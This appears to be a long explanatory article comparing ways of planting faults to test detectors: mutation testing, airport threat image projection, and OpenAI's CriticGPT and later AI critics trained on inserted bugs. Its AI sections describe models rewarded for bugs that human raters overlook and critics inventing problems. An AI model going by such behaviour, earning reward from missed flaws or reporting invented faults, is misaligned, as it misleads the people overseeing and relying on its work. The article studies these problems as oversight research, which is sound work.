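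But the reviewers who had to explain and fix also rejected 16% of the correct programs. If one program in ten had a bug, about six in ten of their rejections would be mistaken. Their low miss rate may also not carry over to ordinary code review. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tested AI reviewers on known defects in pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase), and the best caught about a third. Reviewing a pull request is a different task from judging a program written for a set exercise, so planting the bugs can't explain the whole gap in miss rates.

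### Mutation testing

Planting bugs by hand is slow, and the result depends on the judgement of whoever does it. Mutation testing automates the planting. It also tests a test suite instead of a person. A test suite is a collection of inputs, together with the outputs that a correct program should give, which a computer can run automatically. The procedure has five steps:

1. Start with a program that passes every test in the suite.
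2. Use a tool to make many mutants of the program, each with one small change.
3. Run the suite on each mutant. If at least one test fails, the suite has caught the mutant, or "killed" it, as programmers say.
4. Set aside any mutant that behaves exactly like the original program on every input, since no test could catch it. Programmers call these equivalent mutants.
5. Divide the number of mutants caught by the number that remain after step 4. The result is the suite's detection rate for mutants.

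The developer can then look at the mutants that survived and write new tests to catch them.

*Lecture 2*, from a software engineering course, illustrates this with a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, *a* and *b*. The function returns *a* if *a* is less than *b*, and otherwise returns *b*.

| Version | Result for *a* = 1, *b* = 2 | Result for *a* = 2, *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 |
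| "Less than" becomes "greater than" | 2 (wrong) | 2 (wrong) |
| The function always returns *b* | 2 (wrong) | 1 |
| "Less than" becomes "less than or equal to" | 1 | 1 |

A test suite that used only *a* = 2 and *b* = 1 would miss the mutant that always returns *b*, so the developer would know to add a test in which *a* is the smaller number. The last mutant is equivalent. It differs from the original only when the two numbers are equal, and then returning either one gives the same result.

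Mutants are much simpler than many real bugs, so a test suite that catches mutants may not catch real bugs as well. Mutation testing assumes that competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so many of their mistakes should resemble small changes to a correct program. It also assumes that tests that catch simple faults will catch most complicated ones.

In *On the Use of Software Artifacts to Evaluate the Effectiveness of Mutation Analysis*, DeMillo and Mathur examined the errors Donald Knuth had reported in TeX, his typesetting program. A significant share were simple errors of the kind that mutants imitate. DeMillo and Mathur also showed that mutants could help expose some of the complex errors.

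Missing code is harder for mutation testing to address. The database program in Basili and Selby's experiment never checked whether it had room for all the references it was storing. A tool that mutates existing code has no check to alter, so its mutants give the developer no particular reason to write a test with too many references.

### Mutants compared with real faults

*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared mutants with real faults and with faults planted by hand. The real faults came from Space, a European Space Agency program of about 5,900 lines with 38 known faults. The hand-planted ones came from seven much smaller programs that researchers had used in testing experiments for years. Ten people had written those faults and tried to make them realistic.

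Andrews and colleagues generated mutants of all eight programs by changing a constant, swapping an operator, negating a condition or deleting a statement. For each program, they drew 5,000 random suites of 100 tests from a large pool and recorded the share of the mutants and the share of the faults that each suite caught.

| Program | Origin of faults | Mutants caught (average) | Faults caught (average) |
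|---|---|---|---|
| Space | real | 75% | 77% |
| Replace | planted by hand | 93% | 67% |
| Printtokens | planted by hand | 97% | 63% |
| Printtokens2 | planted by hand | 99% | 93% |
| Schedule | planted by hand | 96% | 66% |
| Schedule2 | planted by hand | 96% | 63% |
| Tcas | planted by hand | 90% | 79% |
| Totinfo | planted by hand | 99% | 89% |

In the program Space, the test suites caught mutants and real faults at nearly the same rate. In the other seven programs, their detection rate was 6 to 34 percentage points lower for hand-planted faults than for mutants. The researchers concluded that mutants are about as hard to catch as real faults, and that the hand-planted faults were harder to catch than real ones.

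Space is also far larger than the other programs, which might have explained the difference. To check this, the researchers looked at how often a single test exposed a fault. The average was 14% for the real faults in Space and 3.5% for the hand-planted faults in the small programs. But Space's mutants were generally harder to expose than those of the small programs. If Space had simply had better tests, its mutants should have been easier to expose too.

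The way the hand-planted faults were selected also supports the researchers' explanation. The people who assembled them had discarded about 18% of the original suggestions because they were too hard to catch, and about 38% because too many tests caught them. Litvak made the psychology errors subtler for much the same reason. Using these faults to estimate how many real bugs a test suite catches would give a figure that was too low.

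This is good evidence against assuming that planted faults are always too easy. It is weaker evidence that mutants match real faults in general, because only one of the eight programs had real faults. Somebody had also already found those 38 faults, and any others in Space that no test or user exposed were presumably harder to catch. The researchers similarly left out any mutant that no test in the pool caught, treating it as equivalent. They had little choice with thousands of mutants, since no algorithm can identify every equivalent one, but some of the mutants they dropped may have changed the program's behavior in ways that were very hard to detect.

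Similar averages don't show that a suite with a higher mutation score is better at catching real faults. Suites could catch 75% of mutants and 77% of real faults on average even if those that caught the most mutants were no better than the rest at catching real faults. A developer would then gain nothing by choosing the suite with the higher mutation score.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) examined this relationship in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, using both developer-written and automatically generated test suites. They found a statistically significant correlation between catching mutants and catching real faults, and it held independently of code coverage, which is the share of the program that a suite runs. A suite that runs more of a program has more chances to catch both mutants and real faults, so differences in coverage alone could have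 produced a correlation between the two.

Mutants can miss many real faults even when the correlation is real, and Just and colleagues also describe limits inherent in mutation analysis. *On Comparing Mutation Testing Tools through Learning based Mutant Selection* compares three mutation tools on Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java programs. Mutants from IBIR revealed about 90% of the faults, compared with about 74% for μBERT and 73% for PIT. Faults that extend over several lines and need complicated fixes are probably overrepresented among those missed, since most mutants change only one line.

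IBIR's lead may be partly due to its producing more mutants, about twice as many as PIT and more than six times as many as μBERT. Having more mutants makes it more likely that one will point to a given fault, but someone also has to run them all and examine the survivors.

### Test suites and readers

The research on mutants and real faults supports the claim that test suites catching more mutants will usually catch more real faults. Mutants are a good test of reviewers only if a person or an AI model who spots mutants by reading code will also spot real faults. That could be false even if the claim about test suites is true, because test suites and readers find faults in different ways.

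Whether a reader notices a fault depends heavily on how it looks in the code, which makes no difference to a test suite. A suite catches a fault when the program gives a wrong output for one of the suite's inputs. A negated condition in a part of the program that almost never runs may go undetected by every test and still look plainly wrong to a reader. One of the faults in Basili and Selby's text formatter was a line length of 31 characters instead of 30. Any test with a line of the right length would expose it, but 31 looks normal in the code, so a reader would have to compare it with the specification.

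Basili and Selby's results suggest that such differences are common. Code readers found nearly half of the interface faults, which are mistakes in how one part of a program uses another, while structural testers found about a quarter. Functional testers did better than code readers on faults that sent the program down the wrong path. Faults that are easy to find with one method may therefore be hard to find with another. Evidence that mutants and real faults are equally hard for a test suite to detect does not show that they are equally hard for a reader to find.

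Testers can miss faults that their tests expose. In the same experiment, the testers' inputs made an average of 68% of the faults visible in the program's output, but the testers reported only about 70% of those. One fault was a spelling mistake in an error message. In nearly three quarters of all the functional and structural tests of that program, the mistake appeared in the output but the tester did not report it. These testers may have overlooked it or thought it too trivial to mention, as some journal referees may have done with subtle errors. Studies of mutants avoid this problem by having a computer compare the outputs, so any fault that a test exposes counts as caught.

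A reader can also learn what mutants look like. A reader who knows that each planted bug is a single swapped operator or deleted line can check the operators one by one without understanding what the program is for. An existing test suite can't adapt this way, because its inputs and expected outputs are fixed before the tool makes any mutants. Familiarity with mutants might partly explain why the AI reviewers in Mahmud's hardware study missed fewer mutants than real bugs in the same designs, although mutants may also just be easier to see.

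## Fictitious weapons projected into airport X-ray images

Threat image projection (TIP) software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices it. The software runs while screeners work, so they have years to get used to planted threats. Many countries require airports to use TIP.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes how threat image projection (TIP) worked at one European airport. The airport had two types of X-ray machine for cabin baggage, each with its own library of about 1,000 threat images. More than half of the images showed improvised bombs, and the rest showed guns, knives and other prohibited items. Each object appeared in four images, from different angles.

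As bags went through the machine, the software added a threat image to 2.9% of them, choosing the image and its position at random. It also had to match the image's colour and brightness to whatever lay above or below it. A screener who suspected a prohibited item pressed a button, and the screen immediately showed whether the item was a projection. If it was, the projection vanished and the screener examined the bag again. If it was not, staff searched the bag by hand or checked it for traces of explosive. TIP systems also alert screeners to projected threats they have missed. The airport's system stored each result as a hit or a miss under the screener's login.

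Without TIP, most screeners would hardly ever find out whether they can spot a bomb. In the European Union, a screener whose detection rate, known in the industry as the hit rate, falls below a set minimum has to take extra training. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, has a similar rule. Managers must check the results every month and retrain anyone below a target that the TSA keeps secret, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The TSA also uses TIP to keep screeners attentive and to give them practice with items they rarely see.

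Screeners of checked baggage often sit where they can't see the bags, so TIP can show them a stored picture of a whole bag with a bomb in it. This wouldn't work at a passenger checkpoint, where the screener would notice that the bag on the screen was not the one on the belt. Staff can inspect the stored pictures in advance and remove any that look wrong. They can also mix in stored pictures of harmless bags to measure false alarms.

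### Why screeners miss rare threats

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an experiment in which people searched artificial baggage images. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold. People who expect to find nothing may stop searching sooner or require stronger evidence before reporting a target.

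The effect also occurs in trained screeners. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport screeners looked for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of X-ray images. Weapons were common only in the fourth set. The screeners detected them better in that set, and the improvement lasted into the fifth, when weapons were rare again. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that threats are present in well under 1% of bags at real checkpoints.

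Planting extra targets might therefore help people find the real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. In one experiment, 32 students searched displays of 24 characters for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of the displays. The researchers then mixed in extra displays, each with a planted target that they pointed out after the student answered. The detection rate for ordinary targets rose from 68% to 76%, with no significant change in false alarms.

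In another experiment, some students saw only one of the two letters in the extra displays. They got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in the first experiment suggests that this happened because students looked first at characters that resembled the letter they had seen planted most often. They inspected about as many characters before giving up with the extra displays (16.8 on average) as without them (16.5).

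If weapons work the same way, a TIP library helps screeners find threats that resemble its images but does little to help them find a new kind of bomb. The match probably doesn't have to be exact. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which planted guns and knives helped people find different guns and knives.

Nobody knows how large the benefit is at an airport. In the letter experiment, the extra displays doubled the share of displays that contained a target, from 20% to 40%. TIP raises the share of images with a target from almost nothing to about 3%, so targets are still rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of seven remedies in earlier experiments improved detection of rare targets. That remedy was a burst of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. In the breast-screening study, planting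 extra targets did not improve detection over having two people check each image.

### How many images a score needs

A screener's TIP score depends partly on luck, because each screener gets different threats in different bags. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, note that a threat is harder to see when it lies at an unfamiliar angle, when other objects overlap it, or when the bag is cluttered.

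These differences even out over many images, and Hofer and Schwaninger wanted to know how many months of results that takes. They compared each screener's detection rates on even and odd days. If the scores reflect skill, the screeners who do best on even days should also do best on odd days, and the correlation should be close to 1.

For 333 cabin-baggage screeners, the correlation between even and odd days was only 0.19 with one month of data and 0.33 with seven months. Comparing successive months instead gave higher correlations, but none above 0.58. For 74 checked-baggage screeners, the correlation between even and odd days was 0.70 with one month of data and above 0.9 with six months.

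Hofer and Schwaninger offer two explanations for the gap. The cabin library was so easy that nearly everyone scored close to the maximum, so there was little difference between screeners to measure. The cabin software also inserted threats into bags at random, so difficulty varied a great deal. In the checked-baggage library, by contrast, experts had paired each bomb with eight stored bags of graded difficulty, and the bomb had a fixed position in each one.

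Buser and colleagues returned to the question with 1.2 million projected threats and 728 screeners over four years. They repeatedly split each screener's results into two random halves and correlated the halves across screeners. From this they estimated the reliability of the scores, which is the share of the variance between screeners that comes from real differences in performance. If a score has reliability *r*₁, a score based on *k* times as many images should have reliability

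*r*₂ = *k* *r*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*₁)

For example, if 100 images give a reliability of 0.7, then 300 images give 3 × 0.7 / (1 + 2 × 0.7), or about 0.88. This formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, fitted the airport's data well. Buser and colleagues used it to work out how many projected threats a screener has to see for a given reliability:

| Reliability | First half-year | Last half-year | Average over four years |
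|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 |

They consider 0.7 enough for a first indication or for comparing groups, but recommend at least 0.8 for decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining. The average screener saw 345 projected threats in half a year, which is usually enough to reach 0.8.

One month is too short to measure a screener's performance reliably. At the same rate, a screener would see about 58 projected threats a month, and the formula gives a reliability of only about 0.5 for that number. A screener who finds 88% of projected threats in the long run could easily score from 80% to 96% in a single month. Unless American screeners see far more projected threats than this, the TSA's monthly rule must send some people for retraining because of bad luck.

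The number of images needed for a given reliability doubled over the four years, even though the measurement error shrank. The average detection rate had risen to around 90%, so screeners differed less and were harder to tell apart by their scores. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

Another weakness is that TIP for cabin baggage records no proper false-alarm rate. Screeners stop many bags for other reasons, such as large bottles of liquid, and the system counts these stops together with mistaken reports of weapons. If a screener finds a real gun, the system also logs that as an alarm without a projected threat. In Hofer and Schwaninger's data, the rate of such alarms ranged from 0% to 19% among cabin screeners.

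A screener can raise their TIP score just by stopping more bags. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, supports a measure of skill that combines the detection rate with the false-alarm rate. By that measure, a screener who detects 90% of threats and stops 15% of harmless bags is about as skilled as one who detects 80% and stops 4%, although the first would score ten points higher on TIP.

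### Threats that look artificial

Screeners say they recognise some projected threats because they look fake. To find out how common this is, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger interviewed nine screeners about how they recognise projections (*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, 2022). The researchers then asked 51 other screeners to rate 600 images from the machines at the airport where those screeners worked. Each image received at least 12 ratings.

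The screeners agreed on two kinds of visual artifact. In a placement artifact, the threat seems to pass through a solid object, as when a bomb runs through the heel of a shoe. In an alignment artifact, the threat lies at an odd angle to everything around it. The screeners also objected to weapons placed where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Few complained about wrong colours, sizes or edges.

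| Problem | Threat in a bag | Threat in a tray of loose items | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement artifact | 3% | 37% | 17% |
| Alignment artifact | 6% | 25% | 15% |
| Unrealistic scenario | 3% | 56% | 26% |
| At least one of these | 8% | 65% | 34% |

Most of the difficulty in placing fictitious threats plausibly comes from trays. An X-ray image often doesn't show which of two overlapping objects is on top, so a threat can appear almost anywhere in a full suitcase and still look plausible. A tray with a jacket and a wallet has fewer plausible places for one.

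These figures may understate the problem because they count only artifacts that screeners consciously noticed. Screeners also see real bombs so rarely that they may not know when a projected one has the wrong colour.

An image can look fake without being easier to detect. In a later study, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 other screeners search the same 600 images, mixed with images of harmless baggage. They modelled how each feature of an image affected the chance that a screener would miss the threat.

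Misalignment artifacts made threats about 6.5 percentage points easier to detect, but placement artifacts made no measurable difference. The researchers suggest that an odd angle draws a screener's attention before the screener has identified the object, whereas someone who notices a bomb going through a shoe has already seen the bomb.

Only about one image in six had an alignment artifact, so the effect on the overall score was small. Without these artifacts, the airport's miss rate would have been an estimated 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions about which features influence which. The screeners in the study may also have had less reason to look for artifacts than they do at work, where a poor TIP score can lead to retraining.

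The choice of bags inflates the score much more. When the researchers left out images with little clutter, the detection rate fell by about 10 percentage points. Real attackers would presumably choose cluttered bags, so TIP scores probably overestimate how many real threats a screener would find, even if every projection looked perfect.

This is mainly a problem with the mix of test cases, like testing a reviewer on too many numerical errors. An airport could correct for it by giving cluttered bags more weight, but it has no sample of real attacks from which to calculate the weights. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend projecting more threats into moderately cluttered bags while keeping some in trays, because screeners might otherwise stop watching for threats there.

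### Real objects carried through the checkpoint

In a covert test, someone poses as a passenger and tries to get a real weapon or a mock bomb past security. The object is still planted, but it goes through the X-ray machine with the rest of the bag, so its image has no projection artifacts.

Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, reported that TSA staff failed 67 of 70 covert tests by Department of Homeland Security teams. In one test, according to TIME, an officer patted down an undercover agent after an alarm went off but missed a fake explosive taped to the agent's back. Kerley and Cook (2017), in *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, asked a source whether the failure rate in a newer round was 80%, and the source replied that they were "in the ballpark".

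The 4% detection rate from 2015 and a TIP score of around 90% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that TIP is worthless. TIP tests only how well people read X-ray images. The undercover teams tested the whole checkpoint, including body searches, equipment and procedures, and they were trying to beat it. Their results show how the system copes with a skilled opponent, but they are weak evidence of how well a screener reads an average bag.

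Buser and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using nearly 1,200 covert tests from the same airport as their TIP data and counting only those in which the object was in cabin baggage. Screeners found 79% of the objects, a lower detection rate than they had for TIP.

Detection rates depend heavily on how well the testers hide the object. The airport's quality-control team had graded the tests by difficulty, and Buser and colleagues estimated how much each grade changed the odds of detection. Their estimates imply that a screener with an average TIP score, at the checkpoint and machine used as the baseline, would find a gun about 82% of the time in the easiest tests, 61% in the middle grade and 35% in the hardest. Two teams could therefore report very different detection rates for the same airport if one ran only the hardest tests.

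Covert tests can also be too easy, because screeners may recognise the testers. The TSA's own airport staff ran about 6,500 covert tests a year, using local people as passengers. In 2015, the agency had a contractor run the same kind of test at 40 airports, and GAO reports that screeners did worse than they had with the local testers. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Staff at one smaller airport told GAO they struggled to find testers the screeners didn't know.

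Despite the gap in detection rates, TIP scores help predict who will pass a covert test. In Buser and colleagues' data, a screener whose TIP score was one standard deviation above average had nearly 50% higher odds of passing. On a test that an average screener passes 79% of the time, that screener would pass about 85% of the time. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a correlation of 0.31 between TIP and covert test results in one set of data and none in another.

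TIP is therefore reasonably good for comparing screeners but poor for certifying them. Someone who scores 90% over several hundred images is probably better than someone who scores 75%, but might not find 90% of real weapons. Covert tests are more realistic, but there are too few to rank individuals. The screeners in this comparison had an average of 2.5 covert tests each, and more than 1,000 projected threats.

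### Testing all the time

Nobody has tested journal referees on anything like this scale. The *BMJ* training trial gave each referee at most three altered papers, while the average screener at Buser's airport saw nearly 700 projected threats a year. The threats appeared during ordinary work, and the screeners learned within seconds whether they were right. They knew TIP was running but not which bag would contain a threat, so they couldn't save their best effort for the test. A false weapon also does no lasting harm, because it disappears at the press of a button, whereas an editor has to make sure an altered paper never gets into print.

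Screeners who are tested constantly can come to recognize the test images. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether detection rates rose over the four years because screeners had become more skilled or because they had seen the same threats before. The airport replaced at least 10% of its test images each year, which means many could have stayed in use throughout.

Screeners would have found it difficult to memorise individual images, though. The two libraries held about 2,000 images, which were selected at random, so an average screener would see any given image about once in three years. But each object appeared in four images, so the same gun or bomb would appear roughly every nine months. Screeners may well have learned to recognise particular objects, which would help them much less with a weapon they had never seen.

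The instant feedback can also mislead screeners. When a screener stops a bag and the system reports that the suspicious item was not a projection, the screener may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues give this as one reason to keep running covert tests, which remind screeners that a threat can also be real.

TIP also needs continual upkeep. GAO found that nearly 14% of US airports submitted no TIP results in the 2013 fiscal year. The TSA had also switched TIP off for long periods on some new X-ray machines because the software was incompatible. GAO later noted that the TSA issued a new directive and handbook in October 2016 on running TIP and submitting the results.

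The TSA uses the results it does receive to adjust the library. It may replace an image that nearly everyone detects with a harder one, and it reviews images that screeners often miss to check whether they are unrealistically difficult. These adjustments are sensible, but they change the difficulty of the test, so the average score could rise from one year to the next because screeners have improved or because the library has become easier.

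## CriticGPT: an AI critic trained on bugs inserted by people

Training AI critics on planted errors goes back to CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that reads code and writes comments on what is wrong with it. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues built it to address a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method OpenAI used to train ChatGPT (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If people overlook a bug, they may reward the model for writing it. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), this becomes harder to avoid as models improve, because their mistakes get subtler.

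Two years earlier, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had trained models to criticise summaries. To test whether the criticisms helped people find real flaws, they had some people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other people found the flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it.

### How tampering works

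OpenAI calls its way of planting bugs tampering. The contractors who did it came from the same pool that rated ChatGPT's answers, and they worked in five steps:

1. Take a programming question and ChatGPT's answer from the data used to train ChatGPT.
2. Edit the code to introduce a subtle bug.
3. Describe the bug as if they had found it in a code review.
4. Run an AI critic on the altered code three times. If it finds the bug every time, make the bug trickier.
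5. Rate and rank four critiques of the altered code, three of them by AI models and one made from the contractor's own description.

In the paper's example, a user wants a Python function that makes a list of *n* lists. ChatGPT's code creates a new empty list *n* times. The contractor changes it to create one empty list and repeat it *n* times. Both versions print the same result until someone changes one of the lists. In the altered version, every entry is the same object, so adding an item to one list adds it to all of them. To catch the bug, a critique has to point out the shared list, not just criticize the function's name.

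The check in step 4 is a fairly weak filter. If a critic catches a bug with probability *p* on each independent try, it misses the bug at least once in three tries with probability 1 − *p*³. A bug that the critic catches half the time would pass 87.5% of the time, and one that it catches 90% of the time would pass 27% of the time. Contractors also didn't always follow the rule. Even so, McAleese and colleagues found that the check made the bugs noticeably harder for critics and the researchers to spot. They also updated the critic twice while collecting the data, and many of the bugs had to get past an early version of CriticGPT.

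### Why OpenAI planted the bugs

Training a critic with RLHF requires people to judge which of several critiques is best, which is difficult with ordinary code. A contractor may be unable to check an obscure claim, may not notice a serious bug that every critique missed, or may prefer the better-written critique. Many ordinary coding answers also contain no serious bug.

After tampering, the contractor knows of at least one bug and can check whether each critique mentions it. Contractors agreed with each other much more about whether a critique mentioned the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained an invented problem. They also agreed more about which critique was better overall when they had a description of a known bug.

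OpenAI used the contractors' rankings to train a reward model to predict how highly people would rate a critique. It then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The paper's token counts imply that the data included about 7,300 tampered answers and 5,700 unaltered ones.

McAleese and colleagues also trained critics without any tampered code. These did far worse on both planted and natural bugs, though GPT-4 scored this comparison rather than people. The researchers suspect that disagreement between raters led to a poor reward model. If so, the planted bugs helped by making the ratings more reliable, and may not have needed to look much like natural bugs. But the critics trained without tampered code presumably also saw fewer serious bugs, which could have hurt their performance.

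### Inserted bugs and detected bugs

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on two sets of known bugs, which they call human-inserted and human-detected. The human-inserted bugs came from tampered answers that they had kept out of the training data. The human-detected bugs were natural errors by ChatGPT, taken from answers that a rater had scored poorly while pointing out a clear problem.

The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find than the detected bugs. They also came from the same procedure as the training bugs, which gave CriticGPT an advantage. The detected bugs were natural but, like the real faults in Andrews and colleagues' study of mutants, they had all been caught already, so they were easier to find than natural bugs in general. Neither of OpenAI's sets included natural bugs that raters had missed, which are the ones they most need a critic to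 find.

Another experiment came closer to testing this. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless, most of them unrelated to code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When contractors re-rated such answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time.

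So CriticGPT probably found errors that people had missed. The size of the effect is less certain, because contractors may accept a confident criticism that is wrong, and OpenAI acknowledges that this sometimes happened. About three quarters of the critic's reports on these answers also did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

### What CriticGPT caught

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on detected bugs (95% confidence interval roughly 58% to 67%).

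CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more inserted bugs than the people did. The paper gives detection rates only in charts, one of which shows five versions of the two models catching between 60% and 90% of the bugs. The people had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think the people did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular Python libraries or the bugs were hard. As with the *BMJ*'s referees, some of the apparent misses may therefore be problems that people noticed but didn't write down.

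CriticGPT's lead over human reviewers could have shrunk on detected bugs because it had trained on inserted bugs, or because people had already shown that they could find the detected ones. There is direct evidence that the training mattered. The basic version of CriticGPT did better relative to ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on detected ones, and the researchers report that it had learned not to mention many types of error that contractors rarely inserted. An unrepresentative mix of planted errors can therefore make a critic worse at finding errors and make its test score misleading.

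Some of the skill carried over to natural bugs. The basic CriticGPT had higher precision and a higher detection rate on detected bugs than a version of ChatGPT trained for a similar length of time.

In a further experiment with harder natural errors, critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic made no significant difference to how often contractors identified the correct program. Contractors saw two solutions to a competitive programming problem and had 20 minutes to choose between them without running the code. Test suites had already shown which was correct. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve such problems and the critic had only one attempt to find the mistake. Still, a good score on either of the main test sets would not have predicted this result.

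### Catching more and inventing more

CriticGPT's critiques contained invented problems and trivial complaints much more often than people's did, though less often than ChatGPT's. In one example from the paper, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only if they are in a folder called "safedir". Its code checked only whether the file's path began with that folder's name, so a file in a folder called "safedir2" would also have passed. CriticGPT caught this security hole, but it also objected that the function opened files only for reading, although the task didn't require writing to them.

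McAleese and colleagues found that critics with more comments caught more bugs and also invented more. They used this to make the critic adjustable. For each piece of code, a search procedure produced 28 possible critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model score + *L* × number of passages criticised

A larger *L* favours longer critiques. The researchers tried four values, which gave averages of two to five criticised passages. CriticGPT's detection rate therefore depends on how many false alarms the user will accept. Without the search, it was more precise but could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on detected bugs. The researchers didn't know which setting would help raters most, and finding out would have meant repeating the whole RLHF process for each one.

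Having a person edit CriticGPT's critique improved the trade-off between comprehensiveness and invented problems. These human-AI teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than people working alone and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did. On detected bugs, contractors preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted people 60% of the time. But the teams' critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. People often kept or deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they mostly filtered out false alarms.

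### Detecting tampered code

People who insert bugs may leave traces, such as an odd edit in otherwise tidy code. A critic could then learn to detect the traces instead of the bugs. To check, McAleese and colleagues trained other models to classify code as tampered or untouched. Small models did poorly, and accuracy rose with model size. The researchers concluded that there was no trivial way to recognise a tampered program.

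That seems right, but the large models may have succeeded because they were better at finding bugs or because they were better at recognising a contractor's editing. We can't tell which from a classifier that gives only a verdict. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time, so they can't have depended entirely on the clues that the classifier used.

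*RXSynth* (2026), a study of crashes in Java programs, found that length alone often distinguishes code with a real defect from its repaired version. A rule that always picks the shorter version as faulty is right about 85% of the time, because repairs usually add code. The rule did better than CodeBERT and CodeT5, two small language models trained for the task. On the 36 pairs in which the repair added no length, those two models did no better than chance, while GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still got more than 94% right. A good check for tampering would therefore compare trained classifiers with rules as simple as counting characters.

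### Critics trained on bugs inserted by models

McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that inserted bugs are "quite different from the distribution of natural LLM errors". They suggest training models to insert the bugs, which might produce errors closer to a model's own and would be cheaper than paying people. Researchers have since tried this in several ways, with mixed results.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, compared ways to produce training data for a critic of maths and science solutions. In one, a model inserted an error into a correct solution and then wrote a critique of it. In another, the model criticised real wrong solutions, using a correct solution as a reference. They scored each critic by how often it criticised a solution and arrived at a correct one.

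| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 53.0% |
| Inserted errors | 49.0% |
| Real solutions, no reference | 55.1% |
| Real solutions, with a correct reference | 58.3% |

The critic thus performed worse after training on inserted errors than it did with no training. Tang and colleagues describe the errors the model inserted as simplistic and repetitive, mostly arithmetic slips and confused variables. OpenAI's contractors, by contrast, had to make their bugs hard for a critic to find.

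*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) built that pressure into the training by setting two copies of a small model against each other on maths problems. One, the "sneaky generator", turns a correct step of reasoning into a wrong one, and the other, the critic, judges whether the step is correct. The generator earns a point if the critic misses the error and loses one if the critic catches it. To check that the altered step is harmful, a third model tries to finish the solution several times from each version. The researchers keep a pair only if the third model succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the altered one.

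After two rounds, the critic's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench, a collection of model solutions in which people have marked the natural errors. The improvement depended on the generator and critic being closely matched. When the researchers paired the latest generator with the latest critic, the generator won only 13% of the time, and training on those games cut the critic's accuracy from 76.8% to 72.0%. They got the best result by pairing the generator with an older critic, against which it won about a third of the time.

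On DeltaBench, which contains longer chains of reasoning, the critic's average score rose from 54.9% to 60.5% even though the share of errors it caught fell from 64.0% to 52.8%. The average rose because the critic accepted many more of the correct steps. This is better for users who want fewer false alarms but worse for those who rely on the critic's approval.

### Making inserted bugs more natural

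Models asked to insert a bug sometimes label it. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) found examples in DebugBench, an earlier collection made with GPT-4, including a code comment that read "Here is the bug". To get more natural errors, the paper trained a model on pairs of similar programs that people had submitted to a programming site, one accepted and one rejected. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) similarly trains a model on real bug fixes in reverse. The model sees the corrected file and learns to reproduce the version before the fix, so it also has to learn where programmers tend to make mistakes.

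Another approach is to collect bugs that a model introduces by accident. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 either to insert a bug into an existing program or to add a feature to it. If the added feature broke one of the program's existing tests, they kept the result as a bug. These bugs are natural errors because the model did not intend them, but the method finds only those that an existing test exposes.

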